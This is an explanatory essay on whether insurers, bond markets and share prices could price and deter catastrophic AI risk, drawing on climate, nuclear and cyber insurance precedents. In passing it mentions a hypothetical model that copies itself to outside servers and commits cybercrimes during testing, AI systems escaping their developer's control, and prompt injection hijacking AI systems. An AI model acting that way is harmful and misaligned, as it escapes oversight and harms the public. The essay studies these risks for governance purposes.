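# Will markets price catastrophic AI risk? The evidence from climate risk

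## What it means for a market to price a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an advanced AI system causes or enables very large harm, from billions of dollars of damage up to human extinction. Some legal scholars, economists and insurers want markets to help control it. Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) had to pay more for insurance or capital when its systems were more dangerous. Outsiders could learn something about the danger from the extra cost, and the company would have a reason to reduce the danger. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whether markets would produce such a price, so the nearest evidence comes from another large and uncertain hazard, climate change.

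The evidence from climate risk is mixed. Keys and Mulder (2024), in *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, report that the price of US catastrophe reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves, doubled between 2018 and 2024. House prices moved much less. Even in the places with the most catastrophe exposure and a rising hazard, higher insurance costs lowered home values by about 11 per cent relative to elsewhere. People value homes for many reasons besides safety, so a modest fall does not by itself prove that the market has mispriced the risk. But the US Congressional Budget Office, in a study summarised in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Rising waters, rising costs*, concluded that house prices reflect only some of the expected cost of future flood damage. The pricing of AI risk might come to resemble reinsurance, where specialists with their own money at stake revise their prices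 every year, or housing, where a known danger can have little effect on prices for years.

### Insurance, reinsurance and the premium

An insurance policy swaps an uncertain large loss for a certain small payment, the premium. In *Paying the Price*, Kunreuther (1998) gives the example of a home worth $100,000 with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss, or probability times damage, is $100 a year. An insurer covering 10,000 such homes should expect about ten fires a year, or $1 million in claims. If the fires start independently, the insurer will see more than twenty in a year only about once every 600 years, and a modest reserve will keep it solvent.

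If all 10,000 homes are instead in one valley, where the danger is a single wildfire that comes once in 1,000 years and destroys everything, the expected loss per home is still $100. But the insurer owes nothing in almost every year and $1 billion in the year of the fire, and premiums of $100 a home would take 1,000 years to add up to that sum. Such losses are correlated, meaning that they strike many policyholders at once, so pooling them gives little protection. Someone has to keep capital available to cover them. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for leaving $1 billion at risk, the cost is $50 million a year, or $5,000 a home, which is fifty times the expected loss.

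Reinsurance brings that figure down. In a typical contract, which Kunreuther also describes, the insurer pays the first $50 million of losses from a disaster, the reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and anything higher falls back on the insurer. A global reinsurer can sell cover against a Californian wildfire, a Japanese earthquake and an Atlantic hurricane out of the same capital, because they will seldom strike in the same year. If $1 billion could back twenty unrelated disasters the size of the valley fire, the cost of capital would fall to about $250 a home. With $50 for administration, the premium comes to $400:

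premium ($400) = expected loss ($100) + risk load ($250) + expenses ($50)

The risk load is the part of a premium above the expected loss that pays for capital and for uncertainty. *Rates that reflect risk* (2016), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, uses the same three parts. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) also starts from the expected payout and adds a load for uncertain and concentrated losses. The proportions in the valley example are invented but plausible. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) cites an estimate by Jung and Jung that the median ratio of expected loss to premium is about 28 per cent for US homeowners' policies.

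A market prices a risk when the price differs, by roughly the right amount, from what it would be if the risk were absent. The arithmetic above shows why outsiders can find this hard to check. A premium should not be read as a probability, because it may rise when insurers think a disaster has become more likely, when capital becomes more expensive, or when insurers trust their own estimates less. With a new technology, that distrust may account for much of the premium, since an insurer that cannot tell whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 will usually charge extra for the uncertainty.

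### Liability, and where it stops

Home insurance pays the owner of the damaged property, while liability insurance pays what the insured owes to others it has harmed. Liability insurance matters most for AI catastrophe because many of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer. They could not have refused to buy a dangerous product or asked for a lower price. Their only leverage over the developer is the law. The developer must pay damages if a court finds it responsible, and the prospect of paying should make it careful beforehand, an effect economists call deterrence.

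Limited liability weakens a company's incentive to account for catastrophic harm. Shareholders can lose what they invested and no more. When claims exceed the company's assets and insurance, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining losses. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the harm it causes. If an uninsured developer with $50 billion of assets has a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected payment is $50 million. The developer therefore leaves nine-tenths of the expected harm out of its calculations, even if it estimates the probability perfectly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insolvency as a de facto limit on liability and cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of the effect.

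### Signalling and deterrence

A price can signal that a risk exists and roughly how large it is. It can also deter risky behavior. Knowledge at Wharton's *Insurance the most misunderstood industry* treats these as separate purposes of insurance, with premiums showing people how serious their risk is and lower premiums rewarding those who invest in reducing it.

A well-designed insurance policy both informs policyholders about their risk and gives them a reason to reduce it. In 1865 the president of Boston Manufacturers, a mutual insurer (one that its policyholders own) for New England textile mills, noted his terms after a mill was inspected. Under those terms, which Kunreuther reproduces, the mill could renew at the same rate if it installed another force pump for fighting fires, and would pay more if it did not. The difference in rates showed the mill's owners what the pump was worth in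 avoided losses and gave them a reason to buy one.

Signalling and deterrence can also occur separately. If a developer and an insurer agree on a premium in confidence, the cost may make the developer more cautious, but the public learns nothing. When a company's share price drops after an alarming report, everyone who follows the market can see it, but the company may not change its behaviour. Evidence that market prices reflect a danger therefore does not show that anyone will behave more safely.

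### Four conditions for a price to deter

For a price to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, four things have to be true:

1. Someone who trades in the market bears the loss.
2. Someone can estimate how likely and how large the loss is.
3. The price reaches the person who makes the risky choice.
4. That person responds.

A market can signal a catastrophic risk if a trader has something to lose and a usable estimate of the risk, but it can deter the risk only if every condition on the list is met.

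The law partly determines who bears the loss. An insurer studies wildfire because it will have to pay for the houses. A judgment-proof developer has no such incentive to study harm it could not pay for, and expecting a government rescue weakens its incentive further. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because the policy would mostly protect other people. Trout concludes that insurance can correct the problem only if the law requires developers to buy it.

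*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies to AI a set of insurability tests that goes back to Berliner (1982). One test is whether an insurer can assess the probability and severity of a loss. Natural disasters are already hard to assess. Kunreuther notes that risk assessors would like records of earthquakes and hurricanes over 100 to 500 years, which they mostly lack. With AI, the hazard itself also keeps changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months, so even a good record of last year's claims describes a different technology.

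Even when a risk is priced correctly, the people making decisions may not face that price. Public subsidy is one cause. Guy Carpenter warns that rates below the true cost distort people's view of their risk and sometimes draw newcomers into danger. Within a company, the finance department may pay the premium while executives and engineers decide when to train or release a model. Trout observes that managers also hold their posts for only a few years, so a rare disaster will probably happen under a successor. He thinks insurance can help because a premium that tracks the risk puts part of the expected loss in every year's accounts.

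The remaining question is whether people respond to the price. Keys (2025), in *Housing, Climate Risk, and Insurance*, calls premiums the most direct information that most households have about their risk, and says that they should lead people to strengthen their homes or leave. Climate and Community Institute's *Are premium price increases really a way to reduce climate risk exposure?* disputes that they do so reliably. It argues that many people cannot act on the signal, and that high premiums leave them in the same house without insurance. Frontier developers have far more money than households, but they may value speed more than any plausible discount on their premiums. Trout favours compulsory insurance, so he has reason to hope that financial requirements would change developers' behaviour. But he doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies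 had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, though he makes clear that this is a hunch.

Each body of evidence below tests one or more of these conditions. Insurers' experience with new hazards, for example, is evidence of how well they can estimate risk. The prices of homes, bonds and shares also depend on who expects to bear the loss.

### Three bands of loss

The answers depend on the size of the harm, and AI losses fall into three bands.

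The lowest band consists of losses that private insurers can pay. Trout and colleagues judge that catastrophes reaching the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market without exceeding its capacity. An AI coding agent might cause a loss in this range if it introduced a fault into a widely used computing platform and shut down thousands of businesses for several days. In earlier work, Trout found that the largest policies on the market, those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions each. Some companies hold several, and he estimated that any one company can obtain at most $20 billion in coverage. US property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, but that money also has to back all their other policies.

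Societal losses are larger still. As a rule of thumb, Trout and colleagues start them at $50 billion, with a grey zone below, and their examples include a collapse of critical infrastructure and a mass-casualty biological attack. For comparison, they put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity. Victims and governments would bear most of such a loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) therefore recommends a private layer of insurance for the ordinary harms AI agents cause and a public or pooled layer for systemic shocks.

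A private policy could still cover the first part of a societal loss, and its price would then carry some information about how likely the loss is. An insurer liable for the first $20 billion of a $500 billion disaster cares a great deal about whether the disaster happens, but very little about how far the damage exceeds $20 billion. It could give the developer a discount for a safeguard that made the disaster less likely, but it would give no discount for one that only cut the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion.

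The remaining band is extinction. Trout calls it "obviously" uninsurable on commercial terms, and Trout and colleagues say that no institution can insure it because nobody would be left to pay or collect a claim. They suggest that insuring lesser disasters with related causes might help control the risk of extinction. This would help only to the extent that the same precautions work against both.

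The boundaries between these bands deserve some caution because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which he led, also has co-authors from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI, Anthropic and academia. The $20 billion figure and the "low tens of billions" are therefore not independent estimates. Companies that sell this cover gain if customers believe the insurable band is wide, and also if a government agrees to pay for losses above it. The exact ceiling matters less than the division into bands, because an answer for one band need not hold for another. Insurers might learn to price the failures of coding agents accurately while their contracts still excluded almost all of the cost of an engineered pandemic.

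## The case for liability insurance as a check on AI developers

An insurer that will have to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. Some legal scholars therefore think insurers could act as private regulators of AI, inspecting developers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Trout (2025) develops a theory of this idea in a law article and applies it to frontier developers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, restates the argument in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 blueprint by Trout and 36 co-authors, describes the data, standards and contracts that an AI insurance market would need.

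Trout and three of the blueprint's other authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout did the research for the law article before he joined, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. According to a note in the blueprint, its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, so the inclusion of OpenAI and Anthropic employees among them does not commit either company to the plan.

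### How cover could make a developer safer

Demand for liability insurance depends on the law, because developers want cover only against claims they might lose. An insurer therefore has no stake in harms for which nobody can sue. Trout accepts that this leaves out damage with many causes and no clear culprit, and that insurers struggle to reduce losses from deliberate crime. Ordinary accidents already create some demand, because business customers seldom buy from a developer without general liability and cyber insurance.

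The insurer then inspects the developer. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but they now scan their clients' systems continuously for weaknesses. For AI, Trout and colleagues propose repeated performance tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Trout points out that such tests are cheap to run on a live AI system, which was never true of a nuclear reactor.

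The inspectors' findings should change the premium. Under the blueprint, an insurer would start from test scores and adjust for the client's safeguards and line of business. It would also track how heavily the client uses AI, because use can jump when a company moves from a trial to full production. Differences between developers can be large. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from similarly capable models from several companies, the results varied widely, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to safeguards. A developer with better safeguards would pay a lower premium, provided its insurer could detect them.

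Insurers can make the most important precautions a condition of cover instead of rewarding them with a discount. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that does not use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). An AI insurer could likewise require protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system) and reject a claim if the client had let that protection lapse. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion post on the OECD's site, recommends conditions of this kind in place of blanket exclusions for AI. Exclusions can also improve practice a little. An insurer cannot prove that an excluded fault caused a loss unless the client kept logs, so the blueprint recommends that insurers require them.

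Insurers may also pay for safety research that no single client would fund. A fire-resistant roof also protects the houses next door, which benefits an insurer that covers most of the street but not the homeowner. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment. They later set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

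Reinsurers have the widest view of the market. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, so a fault at one of them could produce claims from thousands of businesses whose insurers had treated them as separate risks. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to add up this exposure, commission catastrophe scenarios and press insurers to set minimum standards. They think similar pressure on cyber insurers could have led businesses to adopt multi-factor authentication sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware that raised premiums in 2020 and 2021.

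Most of this plan concerns businesses that use frontier models or build on them. It also recommends that their insurers exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier, since one such failure could hit every client at once. The exclusion would help keep insurers solvent, but it would also remove much of their reason to study frontier developers. A developer might still feel some pressure if insurers charged less to businesses that chose its models. Direct pressure would require a policy that covers the developer's own catastrophes, and Trout's law article is mainly about how to create one.

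### Moral hazard, and what insurance would have to correct

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose that an accident costing $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that a monitoring system costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 0.8 per cent. The system would reduce expected losses by $2 million a year, so a careful developer without insurance would buy it. If the developer has full insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer keeps that saving and the developer has no financial reason to buy the system. If the insurer can check that the system is running and takes $2 million off the premium, the developer will buy it.

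Even then, insurance has only restored the care that companies stopped taking because they were insured. Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm overall only where something was already stopping companies from taking worthwhile precautions. He first looks for such obstacles, then asks whether the insurer's efforts would outweigh the moral hazard.

Trout finds several failures among frontier developers. They are racing for a market that their leaders expect to be enormous, and the start-ups among them must grow quickly or lose their investors. Safety discoveries help competitors who did not pay for them. Every developer would also suffer from an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that turned much of the American public against nuclear power, yet each would rather leave the cost of preventing one to the others. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident,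 and the one most willing to race ahead may be the one who most underestimates the danger. Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay damages larger than its assets, as the main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it matters less than these other pressures.

The argument applies best to rare accidents that hurt bystanders. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer can already make money by fixing the fault. Customers are much less likely to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites news reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These anecdotes and opinions make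 underinvestment plausible but do not show how large it is.

### What would have to be true of a frontier developer

Insurers strongly influenced the early nuclear industry because electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without insurance. Frontier developers have trained and released models with almost no insurance against catastrophe, so insurers can't stop their work by refusing to cover them. Trout doubts that voluntary insurance would change this, because overconfident companies buy too little and the richest can use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and cannot effectively challenge it. He therefore wants the law to require insurance and rule out captives.

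An insurer must also be able to judge a developer's safety work. At present, nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the developers, and their systems can change a great deal before a policy comes up for renewal. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to the insurer, as nuclear operators have done with their own industry body. The insurer would then gain expertise, but from the companies it was meant to inspect.

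Because there are few developers, an insurer can examine these very large clients closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. Large limits also prevent an insurer from entering the market in the usual way, by selling modest policies and waiting for claims data. An insurer that could lose billions in its first bad year has to study what could cause an accident before one happens.

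How well insurance encourages safety depends heavily on the liability rule. If a developer pays only when a court finds it negligent, the insurer can reduce its losses by hiring good lawyers as well as by preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was at fault, for a defined set of catastrophes. No liability rule would fully solve the problem of harms that take years to appear. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers had inhaled the dust, much too late for premiums to reward careful employers.

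Trout also favors a monopoly insurer, contrary to the usual preference for competition. A competing insurer that teaches a client to be safer may lose it to a rival that spent nothing on training and offers a lower price, while a monopolist would keep the client and the benefit of its improved safety. The best monopolist, in his view, would be a mutual owned by the frontier developers, because they would share the savings from fewer accidents and have reason to police one another. He warns, however, that a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the industry's normal practice undemanding, because courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with that practice.

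Trout's proposed law would apply to a few developers and to named catastrophes, and would require cover of perhaps $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy could not exclude causes such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical cyber insurance rates. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. He intends that shortage to push developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could make insurers create a joint pool.

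Trout contrasts this with a law that would make many AI businesses buy about $100 million of cover each and let insurers write their own exclusions. Insurers would compete to cover small, frequent claims but would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would turn to their own captive insurers. Trout thinks such a law would do little or nothing for safety. The details of the law therefore matter more than the principle of compulsory insurance, and a legislature under pressure from the industry could easily pass the weaker version.

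### The record of insurers as private regulators

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare technological catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who was liable for an accident and made insurance compulsory, with the government covering the largest losses. Insurers pooled their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers to inspect and rate each plant and adds a surcharge for poor results. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private, so its inspectors could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

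The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the premiums may have included a risk load, an extra charge for an unfamiliar hazard, so the 1981 figure may overstate the insurers' foresight.

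The plant at Three Mile Island had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers when its reactor partly melted down. The insurer's inspections did not prevent the accident, though nobody can say how many such accidents there would have been without them. Since 1975 the law had also required all operators to share the cost of a very large accident after it happened, but this had not led them to police one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to insure their own losses, only after the Three Mile Island accident. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's cover, and the institute's inspections now affect the premium. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%.

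Insurers shared that success with a public regulator that could close a plant. The institute once relied on this power when it leaked damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to force out two senior executives at a plant's owner. The case shows that insurance can strengthen a strict licensing regime, but it is much weaker evidence that insurance could replace one.

Cyber insurance covers technology that is closer to AI. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 per cent of that year's premiums in claims. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work, and then returned to earlier levels. He concludes that insurers price the total risk well, but says that this reveals little about whether they charge each client correctly, and that tight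 limits and exclusions helped keep the business profitable. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance covers only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach at an insured company. Cyber insurers have therefore shown that they can protect themselves while most of the loss stays with their clients. They eventually agreed on some basic security requirements, which is better evidence that they made clients safer.

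The most impressive safety gains come from fields with many accidents to learn from. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries and required insurance, insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists pooled their records of past claims and used them to write safety rules. Insurers gave discounts of 15 to 25 per cent to doctors who followed the rules, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Technology, medicine and public regulation were improving over the same years, so how much insurers contributed is unknown. AI catastrophes would also be far too rare to produce a large set of claims to learn from, although smaller failures with similar causes might partly make up for this.

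Insurers have done worst with disasters they had not thought about. Before September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, and they then withdrew cover or raised its price. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had planned for a pandemic. Business-interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not planned for long lockdowns. Trout infers that insurers can usually price a danger once they have identified it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is.

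That is encouraging for AI, since experts have already described several possible catastrophes in detail. But the terrorism case supports the rule less well than Trout suggests. Insurers charged nothing to cover terrorism even after earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. They seem to need a specific scenario, and a reason to take it seriously, before they price a known danger. Trout's proposal to make insurers regularly work through catastrophe scenarios would address this.

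Pollution offers a more direct test of whether insurance changes behaviour. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution improved companies' conduct slightly at best and sometimes made it worse. Cover for larger accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. His theory predicts this pattern. But a leaking tank is a small, well-understood accident compared with any in the upper bands of AI loss.

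### The objection from Abraham and Schwarcz

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American legal scholars, published the leading criticism of regulation by insurance in 2022. They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but dispute how often. As Trout reports their argument, insurers have little incentive to invest in making a client safer when a competitor can then win that client. Insurers also have little leverage, because a company that dislikes one insurer's demands can look for another that asks for less. Insurers seeking growth may also charge dangerous clients too little. Insurance can then leave companies less careful than they would be without it. An insurer may also help its clients look careful on paper or hide evidence.

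Evidence from several lines of insurance supports this. Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Those that cover employers against discrimination claims have tended to coach them more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating employees fairly. According to the OECD post, before the 2008 financial crisis some insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities that they could not properly assess. The guarantees made the securities more attractive to investors and helped spread the danger.

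Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since extended the criticism to AI. They expect insurers to find it very hard to tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one, and to rely instead on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. A developer that spent heavily on safety would then pay about the same premium as one that did not.

Trout concedes much of this. He answers the point about competition with his proposed compulsory monopoly, under which a developer could neither go without cover nor find a more lenient insurer. This meets the objection in theory, but only by assuming a new law and a new institution. In effect, he agrees with the critics about how an ordinary insurance market would treat frontier developers.

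Where insurers cannot price safety accurately, he says, they can still insist on precautions, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. This reply is convincing for precautions that are easy to check and known to work. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer, but car insurers know what safe driving looks like. There is much less agreement about which measures would stop an advanced AI system from escaping its developer's control, so an insurer might require whatever is easiest to document.

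He also argues that even a crude premium would slow the race between developers. If the price rises with a company's size or use of AI, growth costs more and the company has a reason to do less of whatever is dangerous. But size may be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes while it is still in testing. A premium based on sales or customer numbers would barely reflect the danger of an unreleased model.

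Trout's last reply is that a government agency would face the same shortage of data and expertise. That is true, but an agency could have the power to enter a laboratory or stop a project, and it would not need to sell the developer anything. Trout acknowledges that relying on insurers might delay the growth of public expertise, but he hopes insurers and government agencies would support each other, as they have in nuclear power.

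On balance, the history supports the critics on ordinary insurance markets and Trout on a few unusual institutions. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be effective, and most of the best-known successes involve mutuals. It is still unclear whether a mutual owned by frontier developers would be strict with them. No single company would control its board, but all of them would want low premiums and permission to keep building. Nuclear operators became strict with one another after an accident had damaged their whole industry, and a regulator was ready to act if they failed. AI developers would have to become strict before any comparable accident, while competing far more fiercely than electricity companies did.

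## The case that investors will price AI catastrophe

Investors could price AI catastrophe without a new law or a new kind of insurer, because shares and bonds already trade every day. One investor may understand how AI systems fail, another may follow the lawsuits, and a third may know which companies depend on a single developer. If each of them trades on what they know, the price moves towards their combined view. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market by trading on it.

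Investors' self-interest is supposed to keep prices accurate. If most investors ignore a real danger, the shares it threatens are too expensive. Anyone who notices can sell them short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back for less once other investors notice the danger too. Each sale pushes the price down a little. Short sellers do not need the company's cooperation, whereas an insurer can price a developer's risk only if the developer wants a policy.

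In a January 2023 essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give two examples of investors working out what officials had not disclosed. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, lithium producers' shares rose by 461 per cent, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, inferred from this that the bombs contained lithium, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper. These are hand-picked successes, and in both cases the event had already happened, so investors only had to work out which companies it affected. That is easier than estimating the chance of something that has never occurred.

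### The interest-rate argument

The same three economists argue that the best place to look for beliefs about advanced AI is the real interest rate, the rate lenders earn after inflation. The academic version of their essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), derives the argument from the standard economic theory of saving.

Consider someone deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. She would rather spend the money now, so she wants some return for waiting. She also wants a return for the chance that humanity will be extinct before the borrower can repay her. And if she expects to be richer next year, an extra dollar will be worth less to her then than it is today, so she wants more dollars back. Adding these together gives the interest rate at which she is willing to lend:

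r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption rises by 2 per cent values an extra dollar about 2 per cent less. Chow and colleagues include h in ρ, but the effect of h is easier to follow when the two are separate.

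With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, g at 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4 per cent, which has a large effect on the price of a distant payment. Consider a zero-coupon bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years. With continuous compounding, it costs about $40.70 at 3 per cent and $30.10 at 4 per cent, a fall of about 26 per cent. The chance of extinction within those 30 years is also about 26 per cent, because the price falls in proportion to the chance that nobody will be alive to collect the payment.

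Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people faced only their own deaths and could still leave something to their children. There is much less evidence on whole societies, and according to the essay, Cold War surveys of saving and the fear of nuclear war have severe limitations.

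The bigger difficulty is that good news about AI raises interest rates too. If AI lifted growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year, the same formula would give a rate of 31 per cent. In their essay, Chow and colleagues model both possibilities. They assume that the yearly chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) starts at 2 per cent and rises to 4 per cent. If it arrives, there is a 15 per cent chance of extinction and an 85 per cent chance of explosive growth. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent if transformative AI never comes. But when they raise the chance of extinction on arrival from zero to 100 per cent, the rate rises only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent.

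A low interest rate would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon, but a high one would be very little help in telling which they expected. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in at least 20 years but far below what he would expect if markets thought either outcome was near.

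Other beliefs can also move interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because the richest will control the most AI labour when it arrives. It finds that this competition alone could raise rates substantially. The effect of expected growth is also less certain than the effect of expected extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if AI brings a stream of new products worth buying, extra money could stay as valuable as ever. Expected growth would then not raise rates, but expected extinction still would.

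People who fear a terrible but survivable disaster may save more, because money would be especially valuable afterwards, and the extra saving pushes interest rates down. Fear of an engineered pandemic that killed millions and wrecked the economy could therefore move bond prices in the opposite direction from fear of extinction. If investors feared both, the two effects on interest rates might cancel out.

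### Why extinction risk lowers every share price

Shares react to extinction risk in much the same way as bonds. A share is a claim on a stream of dividends. If next year's dividend is D, dividends grow at a rate g, and shareholders require a return of r, the share is worth D/(r − g). In this formula r and g are the share's own required return, before any allowance for extinction, and its dividend growth. A yearly chance of extinction makes every later dividend less likely to arrive, so it works like an additional discount:

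price = D/(r − g + h)

If the dividend is $4 and r − g is 4 per cent, the share is worth $100. A 1 per cent yearly hazard increases the denominator to 5 per cent and cuts the price by 20 per cent, to $80.

This calculation does not depend on what the company does, so a supermarket chain with the same dividend and growth prospects as an AI developer would lose the same fifth of its value. The loss is larger for companies whose profits are further in the future. If r − g is 2 per cent, the hazard removes a third of the price, and if it is 8 per cent, only a ninth. An AI developer's shares would probably fall further than most because investors expect its largest profits to come late, but the same is true of a young drug company that poses no danger.

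Comparing share prices does not solve the problem, for a reason Andrews and Farboodi (2026) set out formally in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* If two assets pay out in the same future year, extinction would make both payments worthless, so the ratio between their prices depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives. Even an investor who was certain that one developer posed all of the extinction risk would have no reason, on that account, to prefer another company's shares.

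This weakens deterrence even if investors judge the danger perfectly. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and all other companies together are worth $50 trillion, with r − g at 4 per cent for all of them. The developer is considering a project that would raise its profits by 10 per cent but also raise the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The added risk lowers every company's value by about 2.4 per cent. The developer's shares still rise by about 7 per cent, or $73 billion, while other companies lose about $1.2 trillion. A manager who cares only about the share price would go ahead with the project.

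An investor who owned a slice of the whole market would lose heavily in an AI catastrophe and should vote against a project that risked causing one. Large index funds hold portfolios like this, so, unlike ordinary shareholders, they have a financial reason to restrain developers. But they would have to know how much a project added to the risk, and they could not learn that from the developer's share price.

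A general fall in prices could even make prevention less attractive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. A safety programme that would mainly benefit people 30 years from now loses value for the same reason as the 30-year bond. Prices could therefore reflect the danger while people became less willing to pay to reduce it, although the programme might still be worth funding because it might save the lives of people alive today.

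### Costs that fall on one developer

Investors have much more reason to study a danger when the cost would fall on a particular company. A developer might lose a lawsuit after an accident, a regulator might stop it from running its models, or customers might leave for a competitor. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) lists litigation, regulation, reputation and demand among the ways AI risk can change the profits investors expect.

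The share formula also applies when a regulator might permanently shut down one developer. If the chance of that is 1 per cent each year, it replaces h, and with r − g at 4 per cent the developer's shares again fall by 20 per cent. This time only the company that created the danger loses value, and its competitors' shares might rise. Raising money by selling shares would cost the developer more, and executives paid in shares would lose some wealth. Both would gain if the company convinced investors that a shutdown had become less likely.

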